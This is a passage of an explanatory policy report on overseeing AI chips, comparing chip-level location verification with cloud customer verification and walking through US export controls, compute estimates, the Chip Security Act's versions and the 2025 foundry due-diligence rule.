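# Overseeing custom and Chinese AI chips: chip-level mechanisms compared with cloud customer verification

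## Who designs, makes and owns AI chips, and two ways to oversee them

An AI accelerator is a chip specialized for the arithmetic of AI models, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. Ordinary processors can do the same arithmetic, but they take far longer and use far more power, so companies train and run large models on accelerators. The biggest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of them. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Other accelerators include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium chips, and the Ascend line from the Chinese company Huawei.

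Few companies can design or manufacture AI chips, and AI developers cannot do without them, so governments have come to see the chips as a way to oversee AI. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones to China. Some researchers and lawmakers want to go further and build in functions that would reveal where the chips are. They mostly had in mind Nvidia GPUs that leave the country legally and then end up with a forbidden buyer. Much of the world's AI computing does not fit that case. Google keeps most of its TPUs in its own data centers, and Huawei has no reason to build anything into its chips at the US government's request. A rival approach requires no changes to the chips and instead obliges companies that rent out computing power to find out who their customers are. Whether either approach covers a given data center depends on who designed, made, owns, runs and uses its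 chips.

### From designer to user

Merchant chips are accelerators designed for sale to any buyer, such as Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Custom accelerators are chips that a cloud or AI company designs mainly for its own data centers. Google and Amazon have large custom programs, TPU and Trainium, while Meta and Microsoft have smaller ones, MTIA and Maia. All four are hyperscalers, the few companies, including Oracle, that run the largest data center fleets. Chinese accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend and the Siyuan chips of Beijing-based Cambricon, are mostly merchant chips, since their designers sell them to Chinese internet and AI firms. For oversight, they differ from other merchant chips in jurisdiction, because the designer, the buyer and increasingly the factory are all in China.

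AI chips of every kind go through roughly the same stages. The designer determines the chip's circuits, its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it), and therefore its security functions. The manufacturer, or foundry, makes the silicon, and a server maker installs the chips in machines. Someone then owns the machines, someone operates the data center, and someone uses the computing power, often by renting it. Only the designer can put a new function into the chip. The foundry knows who orders chips and how many. The operator knows where the machines are and who has an account on them, and can cut off a user's access.

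For an Nvidia GPU, these parties are usually different companies. Nvidia designs the chip and TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes it. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro then assemble or sell most of the servers. The *Methodology* for chip sales data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia's own complete H100 servers brought in only 20 percent of its data center revenue. The buyer may be a cloud company such as Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave, and the user may be another firm, such as OpenAI. A regulator can choose which of these five companies to put a duty on, but the chip can be diverted at every handover.

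A TPU in a Google data center has a shorter chain. Google designs the architecture. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns it into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, and Google buys the finished chips from Broadcom. Google then owns the chips, runs the data center and uses many of them itself, in its laboratory Google DeepMind and in products such as search. It rents others to outside customers such as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Broadcom is no longer the only design partner. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that MediaTek designs a newest-generation chip for inference, which means running trained models. Some TPUs also leave Google's hands. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all become TPU customers.

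Amazon's arrangement resembles Google's. Its subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Trainium with help from Marvell and Alchip, Amazon installs the chips in its own data centers, and Anthropic is the only large outside user. Huawei also both designs chips and operates them, running a data center full of its Ascend chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that this site has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Until the United States tightened its export controls, Huawei relied on TSMC for the central silicon in its Ascend chips and on imports for the memory. It now depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which also makes Cambricon's chips.

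| Role | Nvidia GPU in a cloud data center | TPU in a Google data center | Trainium in an Amazon data center | Ascend in a Huawei data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Nvidia | Google, with Broadcom or MediaTek | Amazon, with Marvell and Alchip | Huawei |
| Manufacturer | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | SMIC, earlier TSMC |
| Owner and operator | Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave, for example | Google | Amazon | Huawei |
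| User | OpenAI, for example | Google itself, Anthropic and other tenants | Anthropic, Amazon itself | Huawei and its tenants |

Ownership is often more complicated than a table can show. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership explains that outside investors or a data center developer may own part of the machines through a joint venture, and that lenders may hold them as collateral. Rentals can also involve more than one cloud company. Microsoft rents some of its computing power from neoclouds, which are smaller, newer cloud companies that specialize in AI, and then rents it to its own customers. In such a case, a neocloud that checks its customer identifies only Microsoft, not the company running the model.

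### Acting on the chip or on the company that rents it out

A chip-level mechanism is a function in the chip, its firmware or its server that reports on or limits where or how someone uses the chip. Location verification has received the most attention. In this method, servers at known places time a chip's signed replies to work out how far away it can be. Other proposals would have a chip stop working unless its owner keeps renewing a license. The function stays with the chip through every resale, so a regulator need not know in advance who the next owner will be. However, the regulator depends on the chip's designer to build in the function and protect the secret key it uses. Nvidia would be checking on a separate company when the chip is an exported GPU, while Google would be vouching for itself when the chip is a TPU in its own data center. Oversight of Ascend chips through such a mechanism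 would depend entirely on Huawei, which designs them.

Customer verification, also called know-your-customer (KYC), a term from banking, requires companies that rent out computing power to establish who their customers are, and who owns those customers, before or while serving them. The make of the chip does not matter, so Google would have the same duty for its TPUs as CoreWeave for its Nvidia GPUs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such a scheme the US government cannot know how China is using computing power, or how Chinese firms get around existing rules. The argument is sound for providers that American law can reach. But customer verification does not help with Chinese providers serving Chinese customers at home, or with owners who rent to nobody, whether a smuggler's client with a few racks of GPUs or Google DeepMind working on Google's TPUs.

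### How much computing power, and whose

How much these gaps matter depends on how much computing power falls into each. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two thirds of one. The unit leaves out memory, data transfer speed and software quality. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training models, where raw arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

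At the start of 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later sales methodology gives about 20 million through the end of 2025, more than half of it sold that year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, sales during 2026 would exceed all previous sales combined, so the end-of-2025 figures already greatly understate the industry's size.

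For the last quarter of 2025, Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments by designer in the same unit:

| Designer | Kind of accelerator | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | merchant | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | custom | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | merchant | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | custom | 221,000 | 4.9% |
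| Huawei | Chinese | 132,000 | 2.9% |

An oversight rule for Nvidia's chips alone would have missed about a third of that quarter's new computing power, and custom chips supplied most of that third. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, worth 2 million H100-equivalents. That is double the computing power shipped the quarter before and about double that of the last quarter of 2025. The whole market grew at roughly the same rate over those nine months, so the jump does not by itself mean that TPUs have gained ground on Nvidia.

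A few companies hold most of the world's AI chips, whoever designed them. The five American hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google led with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of these were TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. The other four relied mostly on Nvidia. Four of the five run large cloud businesses, so a duty to verify customers would fall on a short list of very large firms. Meta had no cloud division as of early 2026, so it would have had no cloud customers to verify. Beyond the hyperscalers the list is long, because there are at least dozens of neoclouds besides CoreWeave, the biggest.

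The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI's use in December 2025 and 1.19 million for Anthropic's, together about 15 percent of the world total. Google DeepMind's share of Google's fleet is much less certain, with a median estimate of 1.58 million and a range of 1 to 2.5 million. A rule about cloud customers would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent from other companies, but not Google DeepMind, which uses Google's own chips.

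Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. That year Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China, at least on paper, because official Nvidia exports had paused. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

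The 5 percent covers only chips that China bought through official channels or made itself. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of another 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of everything China had, and adding it would raise China's share to around 9 percent. Using customs records, Epoch AI's *AI chips* similarly estimates that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including China's own chips, and 72 percent in the United States. Chip-level mechanisms are best suited to smuggled Nvidia GPUs, and even the low estimate for these exceeds two quarters of Huawei's shipments at its year-end 2025 rate.

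### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so nearly all of these numbers are estimated from financial data. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides reported revenue from computing hardware by estimated prices for each chip model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is close for Hopper and about 15 percent low for Blackwell.

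Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65 percent of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators, including about $12 billion from Google. To convert Google's spending into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU generation from what it costs to make and Broadcom's profit margin. At a gross margin of 60 percent, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. The median price estimate for the TPU v7 is about $12,000. One research firm put it at $8,000, and if that were right, the same spending on v7s would have bought 50 percent more chips.

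Revisions to the Trainium estimate are a reason for caution. Epoch AI first estimated that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on satellite images of two data centers, statements by Amazon and assumptions about Anthropic's share. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data records that it cut this estimate after Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36 percent on advice from experts. Most of the published intervals span about a factor of two, and these revisions suggest that intervals this wide are needed.

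There is no revenue model for Huawei, only a synthesis of outside analysts' estimates, which vary widely. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips that China had made without foreign parts. This fourfold difference makes it uncertain how much Chinese computing power a mechanism in American chips would not cover.

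Epoch AI's figures leave out most smaller designers. It believes that those it does not track, such as Meta, Microsoft, Intel and the start-up Cerebras, account for less than 10 percent of the world's stock, partly because it thinks a bigger one would have attracted notice. The gap may be wider within China. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* that Chinese chip makers delivered 1.65 million AI GPUs, while Epoch AI's 2025 figures for Huawei and Cambricon total about 910,000. The two counts may cover different types of chip, and many of the additional chips are probably weak, but a scheme covering only Huawei would still miss their designers.

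Offshore rental is the omission from Epoch AI's ownership estimates that is most relevant to customer verification. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia GPUs in a data center abroad, Epoch AI assigns those GPUs to the cloud company that owns them. China's share of ownership can therefore stay at 5 percent while Chinese companies use more computing power. Epoch AI's estimates of users do not capture these rentals either, because they cover only five developers, none of them Chinese.

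## Deciding whether a US chip rule covers a given accelerator

The United States controls AI chips mainly through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. To find out whether these controls cover a particular accelerator, one has to answer three questions in order:

1. Is the chip subject to the EAR at all?
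2. Does its performance put it in a controlled category: 3A090 for advanced AI chips, or 4A090 for computers that contain them?
3. Is someone exporting it, reexporting it or transferring it within a foreign country?

If any answer is no, a rule built on these categories does not apply. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require safeguards against smuggling for advanced chips sent abroad. It takes its definitions from export law, so its coverage would depend on much the same questions.

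### Is the chip subject to the EAR?

A chip can come under the EAR in three ways. First, the rules apply to everything in the United States, whatever its origin, and to American-made goods anywhere. Second, they apply to a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is bound for Iran or one of a few other embargoed countries. A bare chip from TSMC's Taiwanese plants rarely exceeds these thresholds, because the American contribution is mostly design work and factory tools, which are not parts of the product.

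The foreign direct product rule covers much of what remains. It brings a foreign-made chip under the EAR if both the chip's production and its destination meet certain conditions. The production condition is met if the maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment comes from such technology. Every leading foundry depends on American tools, so practically all advanced chips meet this condition. In the version of the rule for advanced computing chips, the destination condition is met if the exporter knows that the chip is headed for China or another listed country, or for a company headquartered in one. Separate versions apply when Huawei or certain other companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, take part in the deal. BIS thinks that Huawei's Ascend chips probably could not have been made without someone breaking these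 rules, and has warned companies against using them.

The destination condition matters for custom chips. Suppose Google ships TPUs directly from Taiwan to its data center in Hamina, Finland. The TPUs have never been in the United States, contain few American parts, and are going neither to a listed country nor to a Chinese company. They may therefore fall outside the EAR on that trip, though the EAR would cover them if they stopped at an American warehouse on the way. Nvidia GPUs that a Taiwanese server maker ships directly to a European cloud company may also fall outside the EAR. BIS could close this gap by widening the list of destinations.

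### Does its performance put it in a controlled category?

The categories for AI chips depend on performance, whoever designed the chip. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts one multiplication plus one addition as two operations. Chip designers' published figures, usually in teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), already count both, so TPP is the published peak times the bit length. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, which gives the same TPP.

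Nvidia's specification sheets often list a peak rate that assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its input. BIS counts the dense rate, which excludes this shortcut, and using the sparse figure would double the H100's TPP. Calculating at only one bit length can also give too low a figure, because BIS uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP, and some newer chips are disproportionately fast on short numbers.

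A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters and a density of about 19. BIS added this measure to stop designers from avoiding the controls by selling several small, efficient chips instead of one large one.

BIS adopted these thresholds in October 2023:

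- 3A090.a, the stricter category, takes in any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also takes in chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- 3A090.b takes in chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also takes in chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

BIS can change the numbers by regulation, so anyone classifying a chip should check them against the current control list. The thresholds are looser for chips not designed or marketed for data centers, which leaves most gaming hardware uncontrolled. Computers and circuit boards that contain a 3A090 chip fall under 4A090 with no further calculation. For foundries, a 2025 rule presumes that an advanced chip falls under 3A090.a until someone shows otherwise.

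| Chip | Designer | Peak operations per second, in trillions | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 989 at 16 bits | 15,800 | 3.3 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2,307 at 16 bits | 36,900 | 7.7 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 667 at 16 bits | 10,700 | 2.2 |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | 2,520 at 8 bits | 20,200 | 4.2 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 750 to 800 at 16 bits | 12,000 to 12,800 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
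| H20 | Nvidia | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 0.5 |

All but the H20 are far above 4,800, so their density makes no difference. The bit length matters for Trainium3, whose TPP would be only about 10,700 at 16 bits, the same as its predecessor's. Published peaks for the 910C vary, but no plausible correction would bring it below the threshold, because even one of the two pieces of silicon in its package would have a TPP of about 6,000. For other chips, Epoch AI's H100-equivalents give a quick check, because they also compare peak operations. A chip rated at a third of an H100 has a TPP of about 5,300, still above the threshold.

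Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit just under these limits. Its TPP is below 2,400 and its density, about 2.9, is below 3.2, so neither half of 3A090.b covers it. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it still needed a license to sell the H20 to China because of how fast the chip moves data to and from memory. The thresholds determine whether a rule based on 3A090 covers a chip, but the government can still restrict chips that fall below them in other ways.

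Selling a chip in a controlled category can still be legal. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak performance as the H100 and falls well within 3A090. The US government still allows its export to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), although Nvidia has stopped selling it there.

### Is the chip leaving the country or moving abroad?

In export law, an export is a shipment out of the United States and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country. An export rule applies only when one of these three events occurs.

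A TPU that TSMC makes in Taiwan and Google installs in Iowa is an import. It is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, and its performance is nearly eight times the threshold. But Google can use it there until it wears out without exporting anything. The same is true of an Nvidia GPU in Texas. If Google later sells its old TPUs to a buyer in Malaysia, that sale is an export and the rules apply to it.

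Most of the world's AI computing power comes from chips that never leave the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that only about 18 percent of the computing power added since 2022 is in countries other than the United States and China, and most lawful exports of advanced chips now go to those countries. A regulator can learn a good deal about that 18 percent from an export rule, but not what Google, Amazon or anyone else is doing with accelerators in the United States.

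Renting out a chip in a foreign data center also doesn't move any hardware. If a Chinese company uses GPUs in Singapore over the internet, a location check would still show the GPUs where their American exporter sent them.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces a nearly identical House bill from the same month. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a much longer version to the annual defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

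All three texts define the chips they cover by export category. The June amendment lists 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related ".z" categories, plus any "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items. The ".z" categories cover products that are classified elsewhere on the control list, for example because they contain encryption, but that also reach the performance limits for AI chips. They matter because modern servers usually contain encryption. The phrase about similar items is vaguer, and Commerce might be able to use it to cover a chip like the H20.

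This definition applies regardless of who makes the chip or whether it is for sale. A TPU that Google exports to its own data center would be covered on the same terms as an H100 that Nvidia exports to a customer. The amendment covers only chips "designed or marketed" for data centers, but a TPU is designed for them, so it qualifies even if Google never markets it. The amendment also excludes network switches and microprocessors, except for GPUs "or similar products". A TPU is not a GPU, but it does the same work in data centers, and excluding it would require a strained reading.

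The requirement applies only to chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers to or within a foreign country. The amendment states that nothing in it directs Commerce to regulate chips in the United States. It covers more countries than the present licensing rules, which concentrate on China and other listed destinations. Commerce would have to require a safeguard for chips going to any foreign country, though it could vary the safeguard by region and by company. The text does not specify whether the requirement covers the TPUs shipped from Taiwan to Finland. It uses the definitions of export and reexport in existing law and does not expressly extend the EAR, so Commerce would probably have to settle the point in its regulations.

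Under the amendment, Commerce could accept four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- regular inspections or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- regular statements by an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it still has all its chips;
- location verification through a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

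Only the third kind is certain to need a function in the chip or its firmware. A company certification could suit Google and Amazon, which run their own chips. An inspector can count Trainium servers as easily as Nvidia ones. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, told a December hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The June text would not guarantee that every exported chip is tagged.

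Clauses in the Act also specify that it does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which would disable a chip remotely or outside a permitted area. Nor does the Act direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. These clauses are instructions on how to read the Act, though supporters may describe them as bans. They do not take away Commerce's powers under other laws or stop a designer from building in a kill switch.

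Foundries such as TSMC would be exempt from the mechanism requirement unless they also designed the chip. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding the chips to supply the information, including exempt foundries. For a TPU, that could mean Google, Broadcom and TSMC. This power might be as useful as the mechanisms, but Commerce would not have to use it.

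A Chinese chip such as the Ascend 910C could technically satisfy all three questions when it changes hands within China, if the foreign direct product rule brings it under the EAR. But the safeguard is meant to detect diversion to a "destination of concern", a term that includes every country under a US arms embargo, including China. A location check that found the chip in China would therefore give Commerce no new information.

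Ascend chips could still lead Commerce to waive some of the Act's requirements. Each year Commerce would have to compare foreign accelerators with American ones. It could waive any of the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they did not serve national security, and that existing export law had not dealt with a large enough supply of foreign chips outside the Act. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. If Huawei began selling Ascend chips abroad in large numbers, American designers would have grounds to ask for a waiver.

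### How the bill changed

The original Chip Security Act would have required, within 180 days of enactment, that every covered chip have location verification before it went abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026, and the June amendment loosened it further. Rehman, a self-described non-lawyer, compared the first two versions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) and blamed chip industry pressure for the longer deadlines.

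| | May 2025 bills | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chips going abroad need | location verification | a mechanism that can show whether someone diverted them, as far as practicable | the same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | one year | one year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | mandatory within 180 days | mandatory under a rule due within one year | optional under a rule due within one year |
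| Study of stronger mechanisms | within one year | within two years | within two years |
| If Commerce finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | it must require them | it may require them | it may require them |

The June text also has two intermediate deadlines. Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on the mechanisms it planned to propose and 270 days to publish draft regulations. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the report would be due in July 2027, the draft in September and the final rule in December. Stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030. As Rehman points out, these are the latest dates the bill allows.

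A year is a long time in a market growing this fast. Chips already abroad would not need a mechanism until someone shipped them to another country or transferred them to a new user. Many of those chips would therefore stay outside the requirement for years, although Commerce could still ask about them for its record.

The June amendment also shortens the list of topics for Commerce to study. The 2025 bills directed Commerce to study ways to check what a chip is computing and to change how illegally acquired chips function, which could have led to kill switches in a second round. The amendment omits both and focuses on tamper resistance, with a general clause covering anything else Commerce thinks appropriate.

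Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections would give a smuggler time to move hardware before the inspectors came, and argues for inspections at random or at very short notice. This is a good objection, but "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, and Commerce could require them in its regulations. The reporting duty is a more serious problem, because the June text would let Commerce write a final rule in which nobody had to tell BIS when a chip failed its location check. Without that reporting, the check would do little against smuggling.

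### The Act's place in the 2027 defense bill

Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act, which covers defense policy and spending, every year, so members often attach other measures to it. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a move in July to add three export control bills. The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November the three bills were still only candidates for the final law, but lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that a security scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang had improved the bills' chances (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026).

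The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia has not said so in writing. Foster's account is evidence only about Nvidia's chips, but the bill would also apply to exported TPUs and Trainium chips.

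On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the defense bill. Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocate of the measures put the chance that at least a couple would pass at up to 65 percent, which may be too low now that Scott has agreed.

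As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law, and Congress has not released the final text of the defense bill. Faisal describes the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that it still allows a choice of mechanisms, though its wording could change. For custom accelerators, the clauses to check are the list of export categories, the company certification option and the definition of a reexport. That definition may determine whether the Act covers a Taiwan-made TPU that goes straight to a data center in Europe.

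## Checking who a custom chip is for before it is made

Google, Amazon and Nvidia design accelerators but rely on foundries to make them, and few foundries can. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023. Four of the five largest accelerator designers are TSMC customers, with Huawei the exception.

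A rule for foundries can therefore cover most new accelerators, custom or merchant, through a handful of companies. It also works earlier than other controls, because a foundry can refuse an order before the chip exists. The US government wrote such a rule in January 2025, after learning that TSMC had been making chips for Huawei.

### How TSMC's silicon reached Huawei

American export rules had kept TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. In 2023 and 2024, another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, ordered AI dies from TSMC. A die is a single piece of silicon, and an AI chip usually packages one or more dies with memory. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei processor. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* identifies the processor as the Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo,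 which denied doing any business with Huawei. A year later TechInsights found TSMC silicon in the newer 910C too, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025).

CSIS puts the number of chips Huawei allegedly obtained through front companies at more than 2 million. Senator Warren's letter for the Senate Banking Committee gives a less definite figure, "potentially millions". If these were all Ascend dies with a TPP of about 6,000 each, 2 million of them would equal roughly 760,000 H100-equivalents, before any packaging losses. That is nearly six times what Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

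In January 2025, BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List and issued the foundry rule. The Commerce Department also investigated TSMC, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that the penalty could be $1 billion or more.

From October 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this earlier safeguard was not enough. Some chips reach the 3A090 thresholds with fewer than 50 billion transistors. A customer can also order modest dies and have another company combine them into a powerful package that the foundry never sees. And a contract may forbid the foundry to examine the design file, which is a poor guide to the chip's speed anyway.

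### What the January 2025 rule requires

BIS responded by shifting the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic chip with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or anything finer, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that it is a 3A090.a chip for data centers. The foundry always knows which process it used. The presumption covers a great many chips that have nothing to do with AI, including phone processors, so the rule gives foundries and packaging companies three ways to overcome it:

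- The designer is on BIS's list of approved designers, or counts as an "authorized" designer.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies makes the same attestation.

Otherwise the foundry must treat the chip as a 3A090.a chip. From January 31, 2025, the foundry needed a license to ship such a chip to any country, as BIS (2025) confirmed in a later notice.

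The transistor count is an approximation:

Approximated transistor count = transistors per square millimeter for the process × die area, added up over all dies in the package

If a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, a die reaches the limit of 30 billion at 333 square millimeters, about two fifths of the area of an H100. Two dies of 200 square millimeters have 18 billion transistors each, so a package containing both has 36 billion and exceeds the limit. The foundry can calculate this without opening the customer's design file. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

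Most makers of custom accelerators don't need the count. The original list of 33 approved designers includes Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, MediaTek, Marvell, Meta and Microsoft. Approval lets the foundry rely on the designer's own figures for TPP and performance density, but it does not take a chip out of 3A090. A TPU v7 is still far above the threshold by those figures.

A committee of US agencies decides who gets onto the list. Its criteria include a company's compliance record, its relationships with other companies and its ability to guard against "misuse and diversion of computing resources". A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country cannot qualify.

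Authorized status was meant to be temporary, for designers BIS had not yet vetted. It is open to companies based in Taiwan or certain countries BIS considers low-risk, mostly US allies, if they have no parent in an arms-embargoed country and agree to supply information about themselves. Alchip, the Taiwanese firm that works on Trainium, was not on the original approved list but could qualify this way. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the end of this arrangement from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days.

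Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the chips they make for authorized designers that are known or presumed to fall under 3A090.a. The report lists the designer's name and address, the products and the quantity sold, and includes a vetting form. The form includes questions such as whether the designer appears on a US screening list, whether a freight company is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If the answer to such a question is yes, the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

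This is customer verification applied to chip designers, but it leaves out the largest ones. Foundries do not have to file these reports on approved designers, so BIS learns how many chips a little-known Taiwanese start-up ordered but not how many TPUs TSMC made for Google. BIS has reserved the right to demand reports about an approved designer that raises security concerns. If it required reports on all approved designers, it would have exact counts of chips such as TPUs, which Epoch AI has to estimate from Broadcom's revenue.

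### The November 2026 changes

For much of the time since the foundry rule was issued, it was unclear whether it was in force. The rule relied on a worldwide license requirement in another Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Alper reported for Reuters that the announcement left people unsure whether the foundry rule would be enforced. Tom's Hardware reported that the administration had dropped the foundry rule itself, though the announcement was about the Diffusion Rule. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren wrote that the loophole "remains open today". In August John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to confirm that the rule still applied and to say whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside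 China without the checks.

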